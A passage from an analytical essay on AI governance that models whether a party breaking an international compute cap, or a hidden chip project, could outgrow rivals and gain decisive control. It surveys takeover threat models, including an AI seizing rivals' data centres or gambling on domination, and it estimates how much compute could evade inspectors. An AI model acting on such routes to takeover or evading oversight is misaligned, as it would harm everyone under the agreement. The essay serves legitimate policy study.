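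Assuming that both sides lose equally favors the leader. A coalition of many countries can keep trading among themselves after cutting off a defector, which then has nobody to trade with. If the defector has 60% of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the coalition loses only a tenth of its own, the defector's share falls to 36%. It would then be the smaller economy and likely to fall further behind. The result could reverse if the defector controlled something the coalition couldn't replace, such as most of the world's chip production. A party that planned to break the cap could also stockpile parts beforehand, though this might reveal its plan.

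Davidson's last objection is that a bloc that outgrows its rivals could set a precedent for some of its own members to do the same to the rest. Of 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25 in the same way, and people who foresee this might never join the first bloc. He finds two replies especially convincing. A shared ideology may hold the winners together, or the winner may be a single country whose government can stop any part of it from breaking away.

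The precedent matters to a single defector mainly when it looks for allies. In the example with sizes 3 and 4, one compliant party switching sides would give the defector's side a majority of 4 to 3. But that party would be joining someone who had just broken an agreement, and it would hold only a quarter of the new bloc, so it might reasonably expect to be left behind next.

### How far followers trail the leaders

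Davidson takes the objection about diffusion most seriously. A leader has to discover each technology, whereas a follower can buy it, read about it, take it apart or steal it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century partly because they could adopt existing technologies.

In AI, the follower's delay is currently a matter of months, and estimates depend on which models and skills one compares:

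- **Chinese and American models.** On its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14 months.
- **Open-weight and closed models.** Open-weight models are those whose file of numbers anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best of them had been four months behind on average since January.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro.** The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, evaluated this Chinese open-weight model in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
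- **Hacking.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind at offensive cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap has broadly held. On three new tests, a Chinese model from October performed about as well as an American one from June.

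Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, ranks differently against other leading models depending on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beats the best American models at front-end coding. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranks the model second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

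The delay is also hard to measure because models arrive in steps, as scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. It was therefore more than eight months behind when compared with GPT-5, but five when compared with Gemini 3 Pro. A small gap in scores doesn't establish a short delay either, because a few percent on a test can represent many months of work. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' best models, from Stanford's AI Index.

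### Why the delay is short

One reason is that companies reveal a lot when they sell or announce a product. Davidson's example is OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with inference compute. He thinks that graph alone made similar models much easier to build.

Anyone who can use a model can also train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. Prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

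tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. They think the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A follower that lives largely off the leader's advances would slow down too.

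The effect of breaking a cap also depends on who breaks it. A follower loses part of its supply of ideas when the parties it used to copy hold back, but a defector that was already the leader loses little.

Some of this diffusion would stop after a secret breach. The defector couldn't sell or announce its best model without raising questions, and rivals couldn't distil it without access. All the measured delays are between models that companies have released, so a defector that releases nothing may keep its lead for longer. Governments can also obstruct copying. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

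On the other hand, compliant parties would probably be better at copying ideas than Chinese companies are now. They would have as many chips as the defector had before the breach, and a cap on copies would leave them free to improve their software. An idea that took the defector's ten million AI copies three months to find might take a rival a few weeks to reproduce once it knew the idea worked.

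### Factories in other countries

Davidson also expects diffusion because AI is most valuable when combined with things other countries own. If the United States had the best AI, American companies would earn the most by selling AI services to places with workers and factories. Their AIs would tell German workers how to build better robots in German plants, and those robots would build the next generation there. The American government could forbid these sales, but American companies would lose enormous revenues and might lose customers to Chinese AI.

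Each sale makes the leading country richer but also makes its rivals more capable, so getting rich can conflict with outgrowing them. An individual company gets the revenue and bears only a small part of the harm to its country's lead, so a country with many competing AI companies will tend to sell more than it should if it wants to dominate. Davidson suggests that a government might restrict such sales after a coup by a small group, or that a bloc of allies might do so by extending current export controls.

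A single firm that breaks the cap has less trouble coordinating, because it can decide on its own not to sell. But it owns few factories, so it needs partners more. Those partners may be in compliant countries, whose governments can order them to refuse to work with it.

### Whether a workforce of AIs leaks less

In a reply to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, the co-author of *Plan A*, argued that diffusion would help less than Davidson expected, because people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If the leader's AIs made progress a hundred times as fast as people do, a new product would be obsolete before human engineers elsewhere could work out how to copy it.

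He also expected fewer leaks, because once AIs do the research, hardly any people would know the important secrets, and no human spy could join a team of AIs in a data centre. He thought a company could stop its AIs from leaking far more easily than it could stop an industry full of people, and that the leader would become much harder to hack.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a leader could win even if AI improved gradually. He later found a big mistake in that post. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* attributes the absence of such dominance in the industrial revolution to imitators, who had an entire economy to steal from and decades in which to do it. One corporation, it argues, can hoard its ideas for the few months or years of an AI takeoff. The review adds that a project that never sells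 its innovations may fall behind richer ones that do.

Davidson accepted that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for little diffusion compared with selling and publishing. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier has the same task as an inventor, plus some clues.

If the leader's technology doubles in quality every T months and rivals copy each advance L months later, the leader's technology is 2^(L/T) times as good as theirs. The table starts from an L of seven months, Epoch AI's average delay for Chinese models.

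| Doubling time | Gap if copying always takes 7 months | Gap if copying speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 month | 128 times | 1.5 times |

Kokotajlo's argument fits the middle column and Davidson's fits the last one. Their exchange revealed that Kokotajlo was imagining rivals without comparable AI, while Davidson was imagining rivals that had it. Kokotajlo agreed that if rivals had comparable AI, copying would speed up almost as much as invention. Davidson agreed that in a very fast takeoff, a rival six months behind might be too far behind to copy anything in time. He compared such a lead to having a thousand times as many researchers, who are also much smarter and think four times as fast.

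Just after a breach, compliant parties are in Davidson's situation. They run the same model as the defector, and each has a million copies that could work on reverse engineering. They move towards Kokotajlo's situation if the defector's models improve so quickly that their own models can no longer understand what the defector produces.

I also doubt that AI workers leak less in every respect. A rival couldn't steal all of a company's human experts at once. But a trained model is a file, so a single theft would give the rival the defector's whole research staff, including much of what it had learned, and the rival would only need chips to run the model.

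### One company against the world

An appendix to Forethought's essay considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. In this scenario, the company first gets a monopoly on the best AI, for instance by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's chips. It then controls nearly all of the world's thinking, adjusted for quality. But it must also acquire more machines than everyone else combined before a rival catches up.

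Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual output. He supposes the company buys $1 trillion of it and has nine months left. If its machines can build copies of themselves once a month, its capital doubles nine times, to $512 trillion.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
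|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 4.3 years |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

By Davidson's figures, an economy could double in a month only if its capital were almost 50 times as productive as capital is now. A dollar of capital now produces about 25 cents of output a year, so an economy that consumed nothing and put all its output into new capital would need about three years to double. For it to double in a month, each dollar of capital would have to produce a dollar of new capital every month.

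Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated a more realistic speed in *The industrial explosion* (2025). The number of the world's robots last doubled in six years. With abundant AI labour but current physical technology, they tentatively expect robots and the factories that make them to double in about a year. At that speed, the company would have less than half a percent of the world's capital at the end of its nine months, which is why Davidson originally bet against it.

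Davidson later added a note to the essay that makes the company's chances look better. The one-year figure applies soon after AI reaches human level, but the company would have its monopoly at the end of a software intelligence explosion, when its AI would be much more capable and would have had more time to improve robots. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, he described what might be the most plausible version: a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in a month at first and then faster. If each doubling kept taking a month, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months. To reach $400 trillion in that time, it would need each doubling to take about 13% less time than the one before. Davidson would still bet against the company, but he considers its success more plausible than he first thought.

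Kokotajlo is more confident that a leader could outgrow its rivals. He expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that by the time rivals have equally good AI, the leader already owns most of the capital that matters for further growth. Davidson replied that the leader would need help from companies such as the lithography firm ASML, which could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson answered that even with the suppliers on its side, the leader would lose many months, because ASML's factories contain years of those suppliers' output.

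The defector with ten million copies starts from a much weaker position than this company. It runs about 71% of all copies and its four rivals run the rest, so it has no monopoly on AI labour. It would have to turn its extra copies into a large technological lead before the race for physical capital began. Rivals with more industry might win that race despite having worse AI. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the possibility that a country could lose the race to human-level AI but win industrial dominance.

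### The pace of people and organisations

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who wrote *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), would probably reject the short doubling times. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, though they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Much of running an economy is open-ended, such as deciding what to build and persuading people to accept it.

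Davidson and Hadshar's forecast conflicts with this view from its first stage. They expect AI-directed human labour to raise physical output about tenfold within a few years, before robots take over. *The industrial explosion* attributes roughly a factor of two to more productive workers, another two to people moving into manual work, and three to better-run organisations. If organisations change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, that threefold gain from better-run organisations could take decades.

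A defector might avoid some of this delay by building new, fully automated factories instead of overhauling old ones. It would still need land, permits, power and suppliers, most of which involve people and organisations it doesn't control. A government that broke the cap could override some of them within its own borders, but a firm couldn't.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a lead of a few months in AI would have little economic effect. An economy that doubles every ten years grows about 7% a year, faster than any rich country does today. At that pace, a defector six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have an economy about 3.5% larger.

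## How a hidden project compares with much larger compliant projects

A hidden project has only the chips that inspectors have missed, so it may run far fewer copies than compliant parties even though it is breaking the agreement. Its excess factor, k, may be well below 1. In that case it can get ahead only if its rivals hold back, and even then it may need many years.

### How many chips could stay hidden

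The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario better known as *Plan A*. *Plan A* recommends a plan but doesn't predict that anyone will adopt it. It assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and that about half of them do AI research. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000, or 0.5% of the research total.

The project's supplement on covert AI estimates that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. The median when the scenario came out was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 0.75% of the total. That figure doesn't allow for the chance that someone finds the project later.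 Astral Codex Ten gives the hidden share as 1.5%, slightly above the supplement's range.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. A MIRI researcher guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and added that nobody knows. This looks much lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, but the world had far fewer chips in 2025. If the guess refers to the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of that year, it is 0.05% to 2.3% of them.

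All of these are forecasts, but people have already moved large amounts of compute in secret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's stock, a third of China's compute and roughly as much as the American company xAI had. Epoch AI made one estimate from chips that left legitimate suppliers (median 530,000) and another from sales inside China (median 700,000). The two agree reasonably well given how little of the trade is visible.

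Smuggled chips are only a loose guide to a hidden project. Many went to separate buyers, and one vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Indictments and news reports had already revealed almost 300,000 of them. But Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was three times its median for 2024, so the trade was growing fast. American export controls put no inspectors in Chinese data centres, whereas a treaty would probably require them.

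### Seven percent of the speed

If research speed rises with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model, a hidden project with 0.5% of the declared projects' compute works at about 7% of their speed (√0.005). It would take a year to do what they do in 26 days.

The elasticity σ doesn't affect this result, because the project has 0.5% of both the copies and the experiments.

The exponent on compute matters a great deal, and it works in the opposite direction from an open breach:

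| Exponent | Speed of an open defector with 10 times the compute | Speed of a hidden project with 0.5% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.5 times | 39% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 7% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 1.4% |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.5% |

If extra chips add little, a hidden project isn't held back much by having few, and an open defector gains little from having more. Strongly diminishing returns would therefore make hidden breaches more worrying and open ones less so. Gan chose an exponent of one half as an illustration, and nobody has measured the exponent across a 200-fold difference in compute.

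The next table applies the square root to each estimate of hidden compute, assuming that declared research uses half of the world's stock and that the hidden project uses all its chips for research. The MIRI guess and the smuggling estimates are given as shares of the stock at the end of 2025, and the others as shares of the scenario's 200 million.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock | Speed relative to declared research |
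|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI researcher's guess | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.3% | 3% to 21% |
| Scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 7% |
| Supplement, median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 12% |
| Supplement, 80% interval | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | 4% to 17% |
| Smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 1.3% to 7% | 16% to 38% |

These speeds are calculated as if all declared research were one project. That is nearly true in the scenario, because companies have to make their research public. If twenty companies each had 5 million H100-equivalents and kept their results secret, a hidden project with 500,000 would have a tenth as much compute as each company and work 32% as fast.

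### How long a hidden project would take

Scott Alexander reports on Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project calculated the hidden chips would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce a decisive strategic advantage.

Gan's equations give a rough check. The company in his scenario needs 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts, but would need 32 if its compute stopped growing. Suppose this company starts with 20 million H100-equivalents for research, a fifth of the declared total. A hidden project that starts from the same AI and never gets more chips would then take this long:

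| Hidden H100-equivalents | Speed relative to the company's starting compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7% | 37 years |
| 500,000 | 16% | 17 years |
| 1.5 million | 27% | 10 years |
| 3 million | 39% | 7 years |

The last row corresponds to Alexander's 1.5%, and its seven years falls short of "more than a decade." But the deal in the scenario starts about a year before anyone has fully automated software engineering, so the hidden project would first have to reach that point with its own few chips. That makes "more than a decade" plausible for projects of the size the supplement expects, though it depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.3, the project with 500,000 would need about eight years for the same stretch, if the company still took 32 months.

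Training the AI also takes a minimum amount of computing. Davidson and Houlden assumed about 10^28 operations for the first AI that can fully automate AI research. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 500,000 of them would take 19 months to finish that training run and could do nothing else in the meantime. A project with 100,000 would take eight years.

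Chips also wear out. One participant in an online discussion of the scenario thought that most fail after about five years of use, while the MIRI researcher knew of no good estimate. If half of the hidden chips failed every five years and the project couldn't replace them, a project that began with 1.5 million chips would take 16 years instead of 10. One that began with 500,000 would never finish, because its chips could do only about 86% of the research needed.

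The hidden project's starting point matters at least as much as its size. Because better AI speeds up research in Gan's scenario, most of the work comes early. If the parties signed the deal when AI was halfway along his scale, the project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need four years instead of 17. One of the scenario's authors also says that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal comes deep into an intelligence explosion.

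### Compliant parties that hold back

The 7% figure compares the hidden project with declared projects that do capability research as fast as they can, which a slowdown agreement is meant to prevent.

Gan describes one of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing a company, which requires at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% to go to published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable, or 10 million H100-equivalents if the rule applied to all 200 million. A hidden project that spent nothing on customers or safety would then have 5% as much compute for capability research as everyone else combined, and would work 22% as fast instead of 7%.

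If the declared projects halt completely, even a very slow hidden project gains on them. In the scenario, the declared projects pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts and spend the following years mostly on making AI safe. Five years of research at 7% speed equals about four months at the declared projects' 2029 capacity. That is enough for a hidden project to pass the paused projects, but only if it has already reached their level.

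### Discoveries that reach the hidden project

The hidden project may not have to do all its own research, because in the scenario companies publish their findings and anyone with chips can use them.

Published research alone can't put the hidden project ahead, because the declared projects have it too. Suppose all the declared projects' research leaks immediately, and the hidden project adds its own discoveries. Each year it gets twelve months of progress from its rivals and adds at most 26 days of its own. To make up for having 1/200 of their research compute, it would need software 200 times as efficient as theirs. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it would need a 4.8-year lead, which would take almost 70 years to build at 26 days a year.

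Leaks are more dangerous if the concern is a hidden project reaching some fixed level of ability. With efficiency tripling every year, the 500,000 hidden chips could do after 4.8 years what the declared projects' 100 million could do in 2029. The declared projects would still be far ahead, but the hidden AI might do great harm. *Plan A* therefore slows the search for better algorithms and relies on more chips to make AI more capable, since chips can't leak the way ideas can. It also aims to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or software tuned to particular hardware.

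Critics doubt that this is enough. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but offered no evidence for the figure. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts a version of this worry, writing that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, no agreement between distrustful parties can work, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. This is one of his reasons for wanting the plan to finish within a few decades.

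### Innovations that need only sixteen chips

The MIRI researcher cites an early study that counts against the square-root calculation. About two thirds of the recent AI innovations it covered needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two thirds used fewer than 10^22 operations in their experiments. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations.

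A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run more than 31,000 experiments of this size at once. If it found the small innovations as fast as everyone else but never found the large ones, it would make two thirds as many innovations as the declared projects, far more than 7%.

However, two thirds is much too high an estimate of relative speed. An innovation that takes only 16 chips to test may come after hundreds of failed ideas that took 16 chips each, and the declared projects can test 200 times as many ideas. The study also counts innovations without weighting them by how much they improved AI. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an estimate that algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that is right, a project confined to small experiments would progress at most 44% as fast as one working at the largest scale. The true figure for a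 hidden project of this size probably lies between 7% and 44%, which would leave it well behind rivals working at full speed but could put it ahead of rivals that had slowed to a twentieth of that speed.

A hidden project might also be short of people. The MIRI researcher guessed that without the 500 most important human researchers, progress on frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. An inspector could keep track of 500 people fairly easily. But this shortage matters less as AI takes over research, because a project that has stolen or kept a good model can run AI researchers on the same chips as its experiments.

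### How the level of the cap changes the comparison

The hidden project's relative speed depends as much on the compute the compliant parties may use as on the compute it can hide. A project with 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would work about 3% as fast as declared research using 100 million. If the parties had dismantled most of their capacity and kept only a million for research, the same project would work 32% as fast, and if they had kept 100,000, it would work as fast as they do.

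One participant in the discussion of the scenario argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips wouldn't confer much advantage in the world of *Plan A*, but might if a plan to dismantle the chip supply chain had left the world without advanced chips. Under MIRI's draft treaty, companies could keep running existing models but would have to stop research that leads towards superintelligence, so a hidden project would be the only one still pursuing it.

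The lower cap doesn't make the hidden project any faster. By the calculation above, a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would still need 37 years. It would probably be slower than in the world of *Plan A*, since nobody would be publishing discoveries for it to use. But its rivals would no longer move ahead in the meantime. A halt of five or ten years would therefore be fairly safe against a project of this size, but a halt meant to last for generations would not, because the project would have time to finish.

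The compliant parties would also know less about what a project of that size could achieve. The MIRI researcher discusses a supervised "shadow" project, which would use only as many chips as a covert project might have, to show how far a covert project could get. The researcher has mixed thoughts about the idea, which could work like the security tests in which companies attack their own systems but could also produce the AI that the treaty is meant to prevent.

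A cap on copies can leave a small hidden project with more AI workers than compliant firms that have far more chips. If a hidden project used all of its 500,000 H100-equivalents to run copies, it would have about as many as OpenAI had in October 2025, or 7 million digital workers by Epoch AI's median estimate. Against the five firms that agreed to run at most a million copies each, its excess factor would be about 7, close to that of the open defector with ten million. The compliant firms would still have far more chips for experiments, so they might do better research with fewer copies, depending on σ.

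One reply to the participant's argument was that in a world full of AI data centres and robots, a hidden AI that became smarter than all others could try to take control of what its rivals had built. If a project started with 500,000 H100-equivalents, seizing 2% of 200 million would gain it 4 million, eight times what it started with. In a world without advanced chips and robots, the AI would have to build its own, and others would probably notice. So a high cap makes it harder for a hidden project to get ahead but gives it more to seize if it does.

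### Idle capacity if the agreement fails

The more chips the parties hold back, the faster they could race if the agreement failed. Tom Davidson raises this worry in his "dry tinder" criticism of *Plan A*.

Compute in the scenario doubles every year, so after five years there would be 32 times as much. The same equations imply that with 32 times the chips, the company in Gan's scenario would take about five months instead of 18. A one-month head start would then be a fifth of the total time, up from about a twentieth with the original number of chips.

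Co-author Thomas Larsen's list of further work on *Plan A* includes a variant that limits compute and puts less weight on slowing algorithmic progress. He thinks this variant would also be easier to enforce. A reader who favours this approach, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks heavy restrictions on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. However, hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total. If declared compute stayed at its 2029 level, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would keep its 7% relative speed. If declared compute grew 32-fold and the hidden stock didn't grow, the project's relative speed would fall to about 1%.

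That extra protection seems outweighed by the added risk. At 7%, the hidden project would already need well over a decade, and growth in declared chips doesn't slow it further in absolute terms. But that growth would shorten a race after a breakdown from a year and a half to a few months. The case for more declared capacity is much stronger when the parties start with very little, because a few hundred thousand hidden chips could then match everything they have.

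## When a modest lead would be decisive

If an agreement breaks down and the parties race, one of them will probably finish a few months ahead. That lead may only mean better products for a while, or it may be long enough for that party to take control.

### Three times to compare

A leader has to turn its lead into lasting control before its rivals catch up or step in. Whether it succeeds depends on how long the lead lasts, how long it takes to gain that control, and how long the rivals need to notice and act.

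Suppose a defector works 3.2 times as fast as its rivals for about ten months, which gives it a seven-month lead. It has AI that could win control of the world, but it needs four more months to build equipment and carry out its plan. If its rivals need two months to notice and cut off the power to its data centres, they stop it halfway, but if they need six, they are two months too late. In both cases the lead is longer than the four months the defector needs, so a lead of that length does not guarantee success.

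Catching up may be the rivals' only way to stop the defector. If they match its number of copies at once, they reach its current level in seven months. Each month of delay adds only about three weeks, because they keep working at the capped pace in the meantime. They would catch up after 8.4 months if they took two months to respond, and after 11.1 months if they took six. Of these two delays, only the six-month one would give the defector enough time to complete a plan that needed ten months.

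All this assumes that nobody discovers the breach until the defector has the AI it wants. If the breach were open, rivals could have started adding copies ten months earlier, and the defector might have hardly any lead.

### Bostrom's fast transition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the usual gap between competing projects with the time it would take to go from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. According to KatjaGrace's summary, the leading projects in his historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

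The leader can also win if the second project starts before the leader has finished. Progress accelerates during the transition, so a project that started only slightly later may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Bostrom expected governments that foresaw this to monitor AI projects or take them over. They could easily watch a large project, but might miss a small one designed to be secret, or fail to understand what they saw. He also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage, partly because it might be less averse to risk. A government with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline the gamble, but an AI might take it.

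In a reply to the same post, Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. A reader answered that a project would not need to match the whole economy if it could overpower the main armies or steal what it needed. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a very rich firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs.

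*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that Bostrom's arguments for a fast transition are circular, because they are plausible only if one already assumes that some key part of the transition is fast.

Christiano's point about size applies less to the defector with ten million copies, because it runs more than its four rivals combined. The speed of the transition matters more. Forethought thinks that once AI research is fully automated, AI will more likely than not make three years of progress in one year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would be worth 21 months at the recent pace. That might be enough to break into a rival's computers, but it seems too little to defeat a nuclear power.

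### Kokotajlo's slow transition

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress resembled the industrial revolution but ran 10 to 100 times as fast. He put the chance at 30% or more in that case.

He used the chess rating scale to compare military strength. A player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and he claimed that the strongest country has several times had at least that large an advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910.

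If a 30-year lead was decisive during the industrial revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast. By this rule, a seven-month lead would be decisive only if progress is at least 51 times as fast.

The comparison with 1910 is doubtful, because a Germany moved back in time would lose the trade that supplied its factories and army, and its tanks would soon run out of fuel and spare parts. Even if the rule held for countries, it might not hold for a company with no army.

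Kokotajlo expected some readers to object that the other projects would form a coalition. He replied that AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so sharing research would be harder than organising a trade embargo. This reply is weaker when AI copies do the research, and weaker still when the coalition would consist of parties to a cap, because they already have an agreement and a reason to enforce it.

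The mistake he later found concerns how to measure a lead. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the others lack, and every project gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If every project starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas are a lead of only five weeks. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* concludes that leads shrink automatically as progress speeds up, unless the leader produces much of that progress.

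A defector might gain a decisive advantage from a modest lead. At λ = 0.5, it makes 3.2 times as much progress as each of its four rivals, or about 44% of the total if none of their discoveries overlap. Kokotajlo guessed in the review that a corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage, though he gave no calculation.

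He also explained that he had in mind a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", all with the help of AI, rather than going to war with it. Such a takeover needs no factories or weapons, and rivals abroad might not see it as something they had to respond to.

### The American nuclear monopoly

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not use them to dominate the world.

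The United States would have been slow to turn its nuclear monopoly into a decisive advantage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later. It would have had to fly each one deep into Soviet territory, then occupy an enormous country with an army it was rapidly sending home. The Soviet Union could also have responded without a bomb, since its army might have overrun Western Europe. It had started work on its own bomb before the monopoly began, with help from spies inside the American project.

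In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused, but the United States still did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. Walker's article *Superintelligent takeover*, in the magazine Dialogue, attributes this restraint mainly to "quintessentially human considerations", though it also mentions the huge cost of exploiting the monopoly and a possible lack of public support.

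This makes the case hard to interpret. The monopoly might have been too weak to bring domination, or a less scrupulous government might have been able to dominate with it. A party that has secretly broken a treaty has already shown less restraint than most.

Walker thinks AI could also remove the reasons for restraint. He imagines a country that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch without killing anyone. If such a technology existed, a country could turn a lead into a decisive edge almost immediately, but he doesn't explain how it would work. Submarines at sea and missiles in silos are hard to disarm without physically reaching them.

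Another difference between AI and the bomb favours the leader: better AI helps to build still better AI, whereas owning a bomb did little to help anyone design the next one. However, the defector would start with a much smaller advantage than the United States had. The Soviet Union had no bombs until 1949, while the compliant parties would each have a million copies of a model that was recently as good as the defector's.

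A commenter on KatjaGrace's post cited the Spanish conquests in America as a case where superior technology gave a small group a decisive advantage. Cortés and Pizarro each brought a few hundred men and defeated an empire of millions, Cortés in about two years. Other participants pointed out that European diseases had killed much of the population and that many local enemies of the empires fought alongside the Spanish. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could find allies too, for example by advising one side in a war between people.

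### Breaking into computers

Cyber operations are the strongest case for a modest AI lead quickly becoming decisive. The attacker doesn't need to build or transport anything physical, and many targets are already connected to the internet.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April.

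*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real targets can also be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests with real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult class. The systems that control a country's nuclear weapons are probably at least as difficult as that class.

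Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less sophisticated. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, and the attackers' tools were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

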